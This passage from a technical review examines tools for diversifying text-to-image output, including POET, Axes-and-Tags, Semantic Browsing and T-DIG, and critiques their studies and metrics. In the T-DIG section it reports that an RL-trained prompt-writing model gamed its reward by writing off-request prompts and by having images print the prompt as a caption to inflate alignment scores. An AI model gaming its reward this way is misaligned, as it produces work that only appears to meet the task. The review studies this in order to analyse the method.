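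Labelling by hand avoids CLIP's mistakes, but the result then depended on the judgement of one person who had helped build the tool. The paper doesn't mention a second annotator or any attempt to hide which method produced each image. This matters more for a vague attribute such as style than for the colour of a car.

### When CLIP gets the labels wrong

Because the histograms had misled some earlier testers, the researchers checked how much CLIP's errors mattered. They took 12 of the attributes participants chose, set each to equal shares and generated 20 images per attribute in a single round. The first author labelled these images by hand too. CLIP's accuracy on an attribute was the share of its labels that agreed with the hand labels. The researchers then calculated the distribution match separately from CLIP's labels and from the hand labels.

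When CLIP was over 80 per cent accurate, the score was high whether it was based on CLIP's labels or on hand labels. As accuracy fell, the score based on CLIP's labels also fell (a slope of 0.76, p < 0.001). The slope for the score based on hand labels was only 0.18, which was not statistically different from zero. If the slopes are in the units of the scores, a drop of ten percentage points in accuracy was associated with a drop of about 0.08 in the match shown by the histogram, but only about 0.02 in the real match. The histogram may therefore show a poor match even when the images are well balanced.

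Michelessa and colleagues suggest one possible reason is that the generator uses CLIP to process the whole prompt with the label added, whereas the labelling step uses it to compare the image with the short label alone. They propose comparing images with the full prompts instead. A phrase that mentions both the frog and its colour might be less likely to match the grass.

With only 12 attributes, the test could have missed a moderate effect on the images. It also left out the most likely way for CLIP's errors to do harm. People ordinarily look at the histogram and then adjust the sliders for the next round, as the textile designer with the green frogs did, so a faulty histogram could lead them to make the wrong adjustment. In the test, the sliders were set to equal shares from the start, and CLIP labelled the images only after they were generated, so its mistakes couldn't change them. To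 measure this harm, researchers would have to let people correct their images over several rounds, some with accurate histograms and some with faulty ones, and then count the final images by hand.

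## POET and image galleries: tools that find what to vary

Varif.ai can vary an attribute only after a user has named it, and people overlook attributes. Its "Suggest" button is of limited help because the language model behind it works from the prompt, not the images. POET, which Han and colleagues presented in September 2025, looks for features that the generated images share and varies them. Axes-and-Tags (2025) and Semantic Browsing (2026) use language models to propose attributes and arrange the images in a gallery so that users can see what differs. None of these three tools lets a user set the share of images with each label.

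### Turning images back into words

In an example from Han and colleagues, the generator FLUX.1-dev responds to the prompt "An ancient artist is composing a piece of work" by repeatedly drawing an old, bearded man who is writing, although an ancient artist could also be a woman carving marble. POET detects this pattern through prompt inversion, which searches for a text that fits all the images in a set.

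1. The generator makes ten images from the user's prompt.
2. The software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and adds random tokens to bring the total to 15.
3. It replaces each token with its embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that it can adjust little by little.
4. It picks two of the ten images at random and rounds each embedding to that of the nearest real token. CLIP then scores how similar the resulting text is to the two images.
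5. It calculates which small changes to the numbers would raise the score, and applies them to the unrounded embeddings.
6. After 1,000 rounds of steps 4 and 5, it reads off the nearest tokens.

For the ancient artist, the result was "considering experienced beard apostle writing".

Rounding to the nearest word keeps the result readable. A single small change rarely turns one word into another, so the software also keeps the unrounded numbers, where changes can add up until a different word is nearest. Drawing the images in random pairs favours features that the whole set shares. Each image is in a fifth of the possible pairs, so a word that fits only one image helps in about one round in five, while "beard" helps in every round if every man has one.

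The text still needs interpretation because it usually includes some gibberish and some words that repeat the request. From a prompt about two teddy bears competing in front of a crowd, POET recovered "spectators cried festivals stage teddy couple dolls battle dance handshake". The user had asked for the spectators and the bears, but the generator added the stage, the dancing and the handshake. The method doesn't separate the two groups, because CLIP scores only how well the words fit the pictures.

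The text also doesn't show what share of the images has each attribute. "Beard" could appear whether eight of the ten men had one or all ten did. *Organizing Unstructured Image Collections using Natural Language* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes software that finds its own criteria for sorting a collection of images and then groups the images by them. Liu, Zhong and colleagues have used it to uncover hidden biases in text-to-image generators. Because the images in each group can be counted, this output is closer to an attribute distribution than POET's string of words.

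### Expanding the prompt

POET passes the recovered words to the language model GPT-4o, which sorts them into groups such as subject, action and setting. GPT-4o then writes new versions of the prompt that replace the shared features. The bearded apostle becomes "a young male sculptor" or "a young Egyptian woman", and composing becomes painting or chiselling. If some of the men wear a headscarf and others don't, POET should leave headscarves alone, since the generator already varies them.

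POET is meant to sample uniformly from a list of alternatives that GPT-4o writes, so its target is in effect an equal share for each. The user has no slider for changing the list or the shares.

The text a language model writes can also be repetitive. *Mine, Sample, Render* found that, on all three generators it tested, ten prompts that a language model wrote as a set gave less varied images than prompts built from properties of real photographs. POET's discovery step identifies what to replace, but the replacements still depend on what GPT-4o generates.

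### Weighing variety against faithfulness

Some of the new prompts will produce the same old man again, and others will stray from the request. POET therefore makes an image from each candidate prompt and computes

F = s(t₀, I) − s(t₁, I) + λ × s(t, t₀)

Here s is CLIP similarity, t₀ is the user's prompt, t₁ is the recovered text, t is the candidate prompt and I is its image. The first two terms reward an image that fits the request but not the features the earlier images shared. The last term rewards wording close to the original prompt. Han and colleagues set λ to 0.1 and keep ten prompts.

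The table applies the formula to three candidates for the ancient artist, with invented similarities.

| Candidate | s(t₀, I) | s(t₁, I) | s(t, t₀) | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A young woman carving marble in ancient Greece | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| An old apostle writing a manuscript | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| A racing car on a track | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

The sculptor scores highest by a wide margin, but the apostle and the racing car score about the same, although only one of them is related to the request. A higher λ would separate them. At λ = 1, the apostle would score 0.82 and the racing car 0.33, but the sculptor's lead over the apostle would shrink to a tenth of a point on a much larger score.

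The filter also compares each new image only with the old set, not with the other new images, so ten images of a young woman carving marble could all pass. The only safeguard against this is GPT-4o's instruction to sample widely.

### How much the discovery step adds

In an automatic test, Han and colleagues generated ten images for each of 1,000 captions from Flickr30K, a public collection of captioned photographs. They measured the average distance between pairs of images in each set of ten, on a scale from 0 to 1.

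| Method | Average distance |
|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev alone | 0.24 |
| With expansion by the language model | 0.41 |
| With expansion and the discovery step | 0.48 |

Expansion alone therefore accounts for about 70 per cent of the gain. The remaining 0.07 may not come entirely from better-chosen attributes, because the filter also relies on the recovered text and is therefore part of the discovery step. By discarding images that resemble the old ones, the filter would raise the distance even if the language model had not used the recovered words.

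The researchers also replaced prompt inversion with models that describe pictures. LLaVA-1.5, which answers questions about images, scored 0.437. BLIP-2, which captions each image separately before a language model summarises the captions, scored 0.425. Both scores are barely better than that of expansion with no discovery step. In one case, the BLIP-2 summary described an Asian woman although only one of the ten images showed one.

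But both models were built mainly to handle one image at a time, and newer models can compare several. The researchers left GPT-4o out of this comparison because analysing ten images took about three seconds and cost about $0.05, which they considered impractical at scale. That cost is small for one user with one set of images. Khanuja and colleagues later gave the discovery step to a vision-language model, which suggests what to vary based on the prompt and the first images.

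The test provides little evidence of prompt alignment, because a larger distance can also come from images that have drifted from their captions. Han and colleagues do show a convincing example of new images that stay faithful, in which the teddy bears now race or play chess and are still competing.

### Learning from liked and disliked images

A version called POET-Personalize adapts to the user without changing the generator itself. After each round, the user rates the set and picks a favourite and a least favourite from all the images so far. GPT-4o describes what the chosen images have in common with earlier choices, such as the ages of the people, the setting or the mood. The software adds these notes to a written profile, along with the user's earlier prompts and ratings, and includes the profile in its instructions for the next expansion.

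Using someone's earlier picks to guide the next expansion can make the search more efficient, but it also reduces variety. If someone picks sunlit outdoor scenes twice, the next expansion will tend to keep the sunlight and the outdoor setting, and vary other things. That is useful once the user knows what they want, but less useful if their first favourite was only the best of a poor set.

### What 28 people thought

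Han and colleagues tested POET with 28 people from US college campuses, favouring those who knew AI systems or studied a creative subject. The four scenarios were an advertisement for coffee machines, a travel poster, a video-game character and the interior of a rental flat.

Participants first rated how different the two images in a pair looked, on a scale from 1 to 7. In each scenario they saw three pairs from plain FLUX.1-dev and three from POET. A regression estimated how much more different POET's pairs looked. The video-game character scenario is the baseline, so the figures for the other scenarios are added to the baseline figure.

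| Scenario | Adjustment to the reference | POET's advantage in points |
|---|---|---|
| Video-game character | Reference | 2.28 |
| Flat interior | +0.71 | 2.99 |
| Travel poster | +0.36 | 2.64 |
| Coffee-machine advertisement | −0.37 | 1.91 |

The paper's text gives 0.714 points as the whole effect for interiors, which is more than two points too low. Only the adjustment for interiors is statistically significant. The overall result is strong because people noticed a clear difference in every scenario.

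In the next part, each person worked on one scenario twice, once with POET and once with the plain generator. They could revise the prompt up to five times and stop when satisfied. Satisfaction was 0.6 points higher with POET on a seven-point scale (p < 0.01). They also needed an estimated 0.86 fewer rounds (standard error 0.45), but this difference was not significant at the 5 per cent level, and the true reduction could be as large as 1.7 rounds or close to zero. The abstract's claim that POET helped users reach satisfaction in fewer prompts is too strong for this part of the study.

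With personalisation, users needed 1.35 fewer rounds with POET than with the plain generator, and their satisfaction was 0.65 points higher. Both differences were statistically significant. But the plain generator was also personalised, so the result is further evidence for discovery and expansion together and doesn't show that learning from favourites helped. Testing that would require comparing POET with and without personalisation on the same task. Here the personalised version always came last and on a new scenario, and the reductions in rounds with and without personalisation differ by only half a round, well within their margins of error.

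It is also unclear how much of the satisfaction came from variety. GPT-4o rewrote the prompts for POET, while the plain generator received the user's own words, so POET's images may have been better for reasons other than variety. A third set of images, made from prompts GPT-4o rewrote without a discovery step, would have helped separate the effect of variety from that of rewriting.

### Realism and faithfulness

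Han and colleagues report that more varied images were often less realistic or further from the prompt. One participant dismissed a travel picture that looked as if someone had cropped it and thrown it in, and thought it would put visitors off. Another preferred photographic images because the illustrated ones tended to exaggerate female characters' breasts.

A picture can also look like a photograph but show something unlikely. Only two participants noticed that using a coffee machine at a picnic was odd. The others could easily have given a pair with such a picture a high rating for difference, because an implausible setting still makes the pictures differ. The study didn't ask for separate ratings of realism or prompt alignment, so it can't show how much POET reduces either.

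Han and colleagues report that stereotyped images could persist even when the expanded prompts asked for something else. Other tools that work through text have the same weakness.

### People who do not want more variety

POET's pairs looked most different for interiors, but several participants preferred the dominant Western minimalist look there. This preference made sense because their task was to make a rental flat appeal to different possible tenants, and a set full of unusual rooms would mean more pictures to reject. People can therefore rate images as very different without finding the variety useful.

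What participants wanted also changed during a session. Many began without firm criteria and wanted to see what the generator would make, then later asked for particular things, such as a "rainy" and "cozy" coffee advertisement or a specific breed of dog in the flat. Once they had chosen the dog, they didn't want to see other breeds, but they could still want variety in other attributes. One participant was pleased to get customers of all ages, and immediately wanted to see them using the coffee machine in different places.

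The amount of variety people want depends on the attribute and on how far along they are in their work, so a single control for "more variety" would not suit either the dog example or the coffee drinkers example. POET tries to address this through personalisation, but it has to infer from a favourite picture whether the user liked the dog, the light or the sofa. Asking the user to choose one attribute at a time removes that guesswork.

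Han and colleagues are less willing to accept conventional preferences as given. They point out that users' own prompts can contain stereotypes and keep the images narrow even when the tool offers more variety. As with a provider's defaults, this concern matters more for a superhero's gender than for the colour of a flat's walls. In either case, a tool can reasonably show alternatives once, if the user can then decline them.

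### Axes-and-Tags: one attribute at a time

Gupta, Sarukkai and Fatahalian, in *Axes-and-Tags*, built a gallery in which only one attribute varies at once. They call an attribute an axis and a label a tag. When a user types "a car", the system works as follows:

1. The language model GPT-4.1-mini lists attributes that suit the request, such as car type, background, colour and camera angle.
2. The system picks one of them to explore, or the user does.
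3. The model writes a different label for each image in the gallery, taking account of the user's earlier choices.
4. It also writes one temporary label for every other attribute that is still open, and uses the same one in all the images.
5. A language model turns each complete list of labels into a detailed prompt, and FLUX.1-schnell makes six images, which takes about two seconds per image.
6. The user clicks on a picture to fix its label, and the system moves on to another attribute.

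In the paper's example, the user has already chosen a coupe on a coastal highway. The gallery shows six of them, in red, blue, green, black, white and silver. Camera angle and lighting come next. The user can also rename an attribute, add one or change an earlier choice, but can't edit the full prompt. Gupta and colleagues accept this loss of control because a short label is easier to work with than several sentences. The label "lush garden", for instance, adds phrases to the prompt about the foliage and the peaceful atmosphere.

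The comparison is clear mainly because the temporary labels hold the other listed attributes fixed. If flower type, lighting and petal colour all changed at once, a user couldn't tell which change made one picture better. The labels don't control attributes that aren't listed, so the generator's defaults determine those. Low default diversity helps here, because a generator that always draws the same kind of road will keep the road the same while the colour changes.

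Choosing one attribute at a time also saves effort. With four attributes and six labels for each, the user looks at 24 pictures instead of all 1,296 combinations. But most combinations never appear. Someone who chooses yellow for a dump truck in daylight may like it less once the truck is in a snowy forest at night, and would have to go back to see whether another color looks better.

Unlike POET, the system takes its list of attributes from the request and doesn't check what the generator repeats. It may therefore use a round on car colour, which FLUX.1-dev already varied fairly well in the GRADE tests, and omit the direction the cars face, even when it is the same in every image. It can also propose attributes that don't fit the request, as when the language model suggested brand colour for a request to name a start-up. Some labels are too vague to keep an attribute fixed. For example,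 "dramatic lighting" covers several kinds of light.

Gupta and colleagues evaluated the system with worked examples and user feedback. The examples cover trucks, bedrooms, web pages and emails, which shows that the procedure also works beyond images. According to the abstract, the feedback indicates that exploring in this order takes less mental effort than starting from a blank canvas. That benefit is plausible, but the feedback doesn't establish whether people end up with better pictures, or how often the images differ only in the chosen attribute.

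The gallery shows one image for each of the six colours, so the colours have equal shares, while every other attribute has a single label. A user can replace silver with purple but can't ask for three red cars. The system is designed to lead to one finished picture, and shares don't matter for that purpose. If a teacher needed pictures of ten varied doctors, each click would narrow the set.

### Semantic Browsing: a tree of scenes

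In *Semantic Browsing*, Dorfman, Vishnevsky and colleagues (2026) keep the alternatives instead of discarding them. They observe that recent generators learn from long, detailed captions and follow such text closely. Someone who wants different images can therefore decide in the text what each one shows and use the generator only to draw it. Ruan and colleagues found that long prompts make images more alike. This is a drawback when all the images come from one prompt, but it helps here because each image has its own description and should match it exactly.

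A language model expands the user's prompt into a full scene description in JSON, a text format with named fields. The fields cover the objects, their attributes, how they interact, and properties of the whole picture. This description is the root of a tree. At each fork, the branches give different values to one aspect, such as style or composition, and everything the user or the system fixed earlier stays the same. One branch keeps the current value, so the search can move on to another aspect without changing this one.

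Dorfman and colleagues divide the work at each fork among several language-model agents, each with its own instructions:

1. The Context Analyst separates the fixed parts of the scene from the details that could change.
2. The Brainstormer groups the changeable details into broader aspects.
3. The Decision Maker picks one aspect and writes distinct alternatives for it.
4. The Critic checks that the alternatives fit the prompt, don't contradict earlier choices and are clearly different from one another. It revises those that fail.
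5. The JSON Refiner writes each alternative into a complete new scene.

They split up the task because, without this structure, a vision-language model tends to give generic suggestions. In their example, "A poster featuring animals", the first scene leads to four variations, and one of those leads to four more.

Because the agents choose which aspect to vary at each fork, different branches can vary in different ways. For example, the agents might vary the animal's expression in a poster with one large animal, but the layout in a poster with a herd. The tree can also represent combinations of attributes that Varif.ai's separate sliders could not. For the participant who wanted communal spaces crowded by day and empty at night, one branch could lead to a crowded day scene and another to an empty night scene, without any empty day scenes or crowded night scenes.

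Like Axes-and-Tags, this workflow uses a written description to find what to vary, rather than looking at what a set of images has in common. The description is more detailed than the user's prompt, so it includes details the user never mentioned. But a language model wrote it, and any attribute missing from it won't appear among the branches, even if all the images are alike in that attribute.

Dorfman and colleagues conclude that every variation in their galleries corresponds to a decision that the user can understand. The galleries on their project page provide examples that support this. The abstract gives no figures for diversity, prompt alignment or the time users need, so we can't tell from it how the method compares with simpler ones, such as asking a language model for ten different prompts. The extra agents are justified only if they improve enough on that alternative.

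The proportion of each kind of image in such a gallery depends on which branches of the tree the user expands. Suppose a poster splits into a photograph and a drawing, and the user expands only the photograph, into four versions. Four of the five scenes at the ends of the branches are now photographs, although nobody chose that 80 per cent share. A designer who needs seven photographs and three drawings would have to expand both branches far enough and pick out the ten pictures by hand.

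## T-DIG: asking in words for what should vary

With T-DIG, which Khanuja and colleagues released in October 2026, the user types one line of text saying what should vary. POET and the two galleries suggest what to vary, and Varif.ai needs a slider for every label. One T-DIG user who had requested "a family standing in the rain" typed "art style", and another who had requested a busy market typed "different ages in time".

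1. The user types a prompt, and the generator makes a default set by independent sampling.
2. The user looks at the images and writes what should vary, in any wording.
3. The user sets how strong the variation should be and how many images to make.
4. A language model writes a separate prompt for each image, or a separate edit instruction for each existing image.
5. The generator or an image editor makes the new set, and the user can ask for another change.

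The language model in step 4 follows written rules. Every new prompt must keep everything specified in the original, so "two men" stays two men. The prompts may differ only in what the user named, must cover clearly distinct versions of it, and may be at most 20 words longer than the original. For edits, the model also receives the images and writes one short command for each.

The model writes all the prompts in one go, which matters for diversity. In the *Mine, Sample, Render* tests on GPT Image 2, ten prompts that a language model wrote together gave a Vendi score of 4.32, while ten separate rewrites gave only 3.19. On MAI-Image-2.5, separate rewrites lowered the score from 3.77 to 3.44, while writing them together raised it to 4.55. A language model that writes one prompt at a time has no information about the others, so it probably keeps choosing the same typical details.

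### Measuring similarity in one respect

To train the language model, Khanuja and colleagues needed a score for how much a set of images varies in the aspect the user typed. They took it from TPIPS (Text-Prompted Image Perceptual Similarity), a similarity measure that Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) introduced in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*. TPIPS takes two images and a description of one aspect, such as lighting or pose.

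Wang and colleagues made 24,342 groups of three images and asked people which image in each group was the odd one out in a given aspect. The answer often depends on the aspect, since two cows can match in colour while a different two match in pose. Five people judged each combination of group and aspect, which produced over a million votes. The researchers then trained a vision-language model to predict the votes. If s₂₃ is the similarity the model gives to images 2 and 3, the predicted chance that people pick image 1 is

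exp(s₂₃ / τ) / (exp(s₂₃ / τ) + exp(s₁₃ / τ) + exp(s₁₂ / τ))

where τ controls how sharply the chance responds to differences in similarity. With similarities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, in that order, and τ = 0.2, image 1 gets a chance of 93 per cent.

TPIPS picked the same image as a randomly chosen annotator about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 58.4 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best existing model in the test, 50.5 per cent for DreamSim, a similarity measure that ignores the aspect, and 33.3 per cent for guessing. TPIPS came close to the 67.5 per cent rate at which two annotators agreed with each other, but a model could exceed that rate by always choosing the majority's image. When five votes split four to one, for example, such a model would match 80 per cent of the votes, while two votes drawn at random would match each other 68 per cent of the time.

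TPIPS also can't fully separate an aspect from the object that has it. When Wang and colleagues compared images by the number of objects, a picture of two ducks scored as closer to other pairs of ducks than to pairs of other objects. Training a tool on this score could therefore give it some reward for changing the object when the user asked only for a different number.

T-DIG uses the user's request as the aspect and computes the rescaled Vendi score from the resulting similarities. A score of 0 means the images are all alike in the requested respect, and 1 means they are entirely different. This score is called the requested variety below.

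### Why variety alone is a bad reward

Khanuja and colleagues trained versions of the language model Qwen3.5 with a method called GRPO. For each request, the model writes several sets of prompts, the image generator makes images from them, and software scores the images. Training then makes the model more likely to write the sets that score above the group's average and less likely to write the others, while the image generator stays unchanged.

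The training requests started from 23,020 prompts that people had written for image generators. GPT-5.6 Luna, a language model, had filtered them to keep only prompts that left at least three visible attributes open. Gemini 3.8 Flash then processed images made from the prompts and suggested what to vary, using requests written by people as examples.

The reward is the requested variety minus three penalties. To see what each penalty does, the researchers added them one at a time, using the generator FLUX.2 klein. The table gives prompt alignment as VQAScore, the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows the prompt. HPSv3 is a newer version of the preference score HPSv2.

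| Reward | Requested variety | VQAScore | HPSv3 | Words per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.333 | 0.865 | 12.34 | 18 |
| Variety only | 0.617 | 0.228 | 1.44 | 90 |
| With alignment penalty | 0.458 | 0.857 | 11.64 | 123 |
| With length penalty as well | 0.475 | 0.845 | 11.38 | 34 |
| With preference penalty as well | 0.454 | 0.849 | 12.35 | 29 |

When the model was rewarded only for variety, it learned to write prompts whose images had little to do with the request. Four pictures of unrelated things differ in almost any respect, so they score high.

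A penalty for losing alignment with the original prompt restored most of it, but the prompts grew to an average of 123 words. The extra description introduced changes that nobody had asked for. Some generators would also cut off part of such long prompts. For example, the CLIP text encoder in Stable Diffusion 3.5 reads only 77 tokens.

The length penalty shortened the prompts to 34 words, but the model then learned to raise its reward by adding instructions to print the original prompt as a caption inside the picture. A picture with "a dog on a beach" written across it can score well for alignment however it shows the dog, but people like such pictures less. The preference penalty removed that advantage and returned HPSv3 to its level before training, while reducing variety by only 0.02.

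The final reward still has gaps, so with further training the model starts to add extra people or overload the images with detail. All four of the main generators end up with a requested variety between 0.35 and 0.40. Khanuja and colleagues conclude that the score saturates there, but the variety-only version reached 0.617 on one of the same generators. A better explanation may be that images can't differ much more, as measured by TPIPS, and still match the prompt.

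### Results on four generators

The main test used about 400 requests that people had typed while using T-DIG, with four images per request. The table gives the requested variety, with the change in VQAScore compared with independent sampling in brackets. Parmar and colleagues designed Scaling Group Inference, which keeps a varied selection from many candidates, and *CADS* adds fading noise to the encoded prompt.

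| Generator | Independent sampling | Scaling Group Inference | CADS | T-DIG before training | T-DIG at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 0.124 | 0.168 (−0.4%) | 0.293 (−9.1%) | 0.268 (−3.3%) | 0.379 (−3.3%) |
| FLUX.2 klein | 0.143 | 0.177 (+0.1%) | 0.276 (−3.4%) | 0.281 (−3.2%) | 0.395 (−5.1%) |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.202 | 0.253 (−1.5%) | 0.284 (−7.5%) | 0.283 (−3.5%) | 0.346 (−0.3%) |
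| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.211 | about 0.26 (−1.4%) | 0.298 (−5.2%) | 0.290 (+2.1%) | 0.359 (+1.6%) |

T-DIG helped most where the default images were most alike. When the results are converted back to Vendi scores, the average set from Qwen-Image went from 1.4 effectively different images to 2.1, and the average set from FLUX.2 klein went from 1.4 to 2.2. Both models improved clearly but still reached only about two out of a possible four.

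Scaling Group Inference kept nearly all the alignment but added little of the variety people had requested. It can only choose among images that the generator already makes, and each of these two newer generators makes images that are very similar to one another. Gaurav Parmar, who led the work on Scaling Group Inference, also co-wrote T-DIG, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain its weak results.

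CADS changed the images a great deal, but less often in the requested way. On Qwen-Image, CADS scored 0.502 for general variety, measured with DINO, and T-DIG scored 0.542. The gap in requested variety was wider, with CADS at 0.293 and T-DIG at 0.379. By DreamSim, another general measure, CADS produced more varied sets than T-DIG on three of the four generators. However, its HPSv3 score fell by 14 to 24 per cent, while T-DIG's stayed within 6 per cent of independent sampling on every generator except FLUX.2 klein, where it fell by 10 per cent.

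This comparison may favor T-DIG for two reasons. Khanuja and colleagues ran CADS on the newer generators with settings chosen for an older Stable Diffusion model, so better settings might have narrowed the gap. T-DIG's training reward also included TPIPS, VQAScore and HPSv3, the measures on which it does best. On CLIPScore, which was not part of the reward, T-DIG did worse than CADS on two generators (78.4 against 81.1 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and 74.1 against 76.9 on FLUX.2 klein) and better on the other two. The evidence that T-DIG produces more of the requested variety is stronger than the evidence that it follows the prompt more closely.

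A fourth method in the comparison, PAG, also trains a language model to rewrite prompts, but without telling it what should vary. On Qwen-Image, PAG reached a requested variety of only 0.218 and lost 18 per cent of its alignment. Training a language model to rewrite prompts therefore does not by itself explain T-DIG's results.

T-DIG adds little to the waiting time. The medium-sized language model takes a median of 0.59 seconds to write four prompts, while Qwen-Image and the Stable Diffusion models take 5 to 11 seconds to draw four images. FLUX.2 klein draws them in 1.5 seconds, so even the smallest language model, which takes 0.40 seconds, adds about 27 per cent. The smallest model did nearly as well as the largest, so a provider could use it instead. CADS adds almost no computation. Scaling Group Inference runs the generator's network 184 times in a typical set-up that Parmar and colleagues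 describe (64 candidates, four final images and 20 steps), compared with 80 times for ordinary sampling.

### How much comes from training

In every row of the table, the untrained language model provides a little over half of the full gain. On Qwen-Image, for example, requested variety rises from 0.124 to 0.268 with the untrained model and to 0.379 with the trained one. Both models get the same instructions and the same user request, so over half of the benefit comes from telling a language model what should vary and having it write a different prompt for each image.

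This fits a broader comparison in *The Intricate Dance of Prompt Complexity, Quality, Diversity, and Consistency* (Zhang, Courville and colleagues, 2025). Of the methods they tested that leave the generator unchanged, expanding the prompt with a language model scored highest for both diversity and aesthetics. They also found that such methods gain diversity partly by producing images unlike any real ones.

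Tests on two proprietary generators support the same conclusion. Nobody outside OpenAI and Google can retrain these generators, and training a new language model for each would be expensive, so Khanuja and colleagues reused ones they had trained on open generators. They tried 50 prompts and, for comparison, gave the same instructions to two general-purpose language models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

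| | GPT Image 2 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| Gain with T-DIG trained on Qwen-Image | +0.27 | +0.20 |
| Gain with T-DIG trained on FLUX.2 klein | +0.26 | +0.19 |
| Gain with T-DIG trained on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | +0.23 | +0.17 |
| Gain with a general-purpose language model | +0.19 | +0.15 |

The training carries over to generators that weren't used in it. But someone without T-DIG could get about 70 to 75 per cent of the best result by giving T-DIG's instructions to an ordinary chatbot and sending the resulting prompts to the generator one by one. The trained model's extra variety reduced alignment somewhat. VQAScore fell by 0.02 on GPT Image 2 and 0.05 on the Gemini generator, and HPSv3 fell by 9 and 7 per cent. The VQAScore drops were 0.01 and 0.03 larger than with the general-purpose models.

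Training may add some variety that the user didn't request. On Qwen-Image, it raised the DINO score, which measures variety regardless of the request, from 0.364 to 0.542. A requested change of art style would also raise that score, so the increase alone doesn't show whether the added variety was unrequested. But one participant who had asked for different women, expressions and clothing colours found that the hair colour had also changed, although the prompt specified it.

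### What users and raters thought

In the first of two studies, 58 people recruited through the research platform Prolific used T-DIG for their own ideas and made 405 requests. On average they rated the variety 3.95 out of 5 and the match with the prompt 4.09. Requesting variations was more useful than accepting the default set for 89 per cent of them, and 96 per cent enjoyed the tool.

One participant asked to vary the material of a golden mechanical butterfly and liked a stained-glass version best, calling it "an option I wouldn't have thought of". Another asked to vary a street musician's clothing and was pleased that the guitar and the city stayed the same.

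The 89 per cent figure is good evidence that people want more than the default images. It doesn't show that T-DIG is the best way to get them, because nobody compared it with rewriting the prompt by hand or with a tool like Varif.ai. The ratings might also be generous because people had just enjoyed a new tool.

The second study is a stronger test because the raters did not know which method had made which images. They compared a set T-DIG made at half strength with a set from another method, and gave about 2,400 ratings in all. The ranges in the table cover the four generators. In the last column, T-DIG wins only if its set was more varied in the requested respect and matched the prompt at least as well.

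| Method | Average variety rating out of 10 | Comparisons that T-DIG won |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 2.4–3.9 | 57–83% |
| Scaling Group Inference | 3.2–5.1 | 43–76% |
| CADS | 3.9–5.1 | 61–81% |
| T-DIG before training | 5.6–6.9 | 48–58% |
| T-DIG at half strength | 7.4–8.3 | – |

T-DIG was trained and tested on the same similarity score, TPIPS, so the language model might only have learned to exploit flaws in that score. These ratings are the best evidence against that, because people noticed the extra variety in every comparison, including the one with the untrained model. The ratings also support the finding that much of the gain comes without training. Using the midpoint of each range, the untrained model achieves about two thirds of the increase in rated variety from independent sampling to the trained version.

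The figures for single generators are much less certain, because the 405 requests are spread over four generators and four rival methods, leaving about 25 comparisons behind each percentage. At that sample size, a win rate of 68 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 48 to 83 per cent. The win rates over the untrained model are around half, but the remaining cases include ties and split votes as well as losses, so the untrained model may have won far fewer than half.

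Some of the requests also don't suit a score for variety. One person with pictures of a sleeping lioness typed "change lighting to evening", and another typed "cartoon style". Both probably wanted the same change in every image, but a set with four different kinds of lighting would score higher than four evening scenes. Khanuja and colleagues don't report how many requests were like this.

### Requests that failed

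The most common failures were in varying camera angle, framing and distance. A participant who wanted different angles tried editing the images, generating new ones and changing the prompt, but nothing worked. In another set, the cookies and kitchens varied but the camera position didn't. Khanuja and colleagues conclude that prompts alone can't fix this and suggest training the generator together with the language model.

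Poses were often static too, and one participant who hoped for flapping wings got none. Some participants asked for a new illustration style and got different architecture in the drawing instead. At high strength, the images sometimes lost part of the prompt. One participant wanted an alien on a cloud, unnoticed by the people below. The images became more varied, but they had no cloud and didn't show the alien going unnoticed.

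About half the participants thought the strength control was badly calibrated, and one described its effect as "either very subtle and fine or outrageous". The control scales the changes that training made to the language model's weights. At zero, the untrained model writes the prompts, so even that setting produces a good deal of variety. On FLUX.2 klein, the average requested variety was 0.281 at zero, 0.371 at half strength and 0.395 at full strength. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, it fell slightly between half and full strength, from 0.357 to 0.346. Moving the control from half to full strength therefore changes little on average, although individual sets can apparently change a lot.

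T-DIG also applies a single strength of variation to everything in the request. A participant making pictures of a chef wanted large differences in race and gender and small ones in the outfit, but could not ask for this. Participants most often requested a way to pick one image and vary only that one. T-DIG let them keep a whole image but not, for example, one person's position in it. Flaws already in the pictures grew worse with each round of editing.

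### Proportions

T-DIG has no setting for what share of the images gets each label. Since it accepts any wording, a user could type "three women and one man", but Khanuja and colleagues didn't test whether the images would match such a request.

The language model is trained on the requested variety score, which is higher for an even split even when the user has asked for an uneven one. For a set of four images that differ only in gender, the score is at most 0.33 with two women and two men, and 0.25 with three women and one man. The written rules likewise require the model to cover distinct versions rather than match the requested shares.

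Some labels repeat even when a user wants every image to be different. One person who asked for different races got images of four women, two of whom looked Asian. The repetition is easy to see in four images, but in a larger set the user would have to count, because T-DIG shows no histogram like Varif.ai's.

Written requests make it easy to say how attributes should go together, which Varif.ai's separate sliders can't express. One participant with a picture of people on a rollercoaster wanted everyone in each image to share one feeling, which would vary between images from joy to terror. The person who wanted communal spaces crowded by day and empty at night could also type that request. A language model that writes all the prompts together could also put women in seven of them and men in three, but to do this reliably, T-DIG would need a reward for matching the requested shares and a count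 of the finished images.
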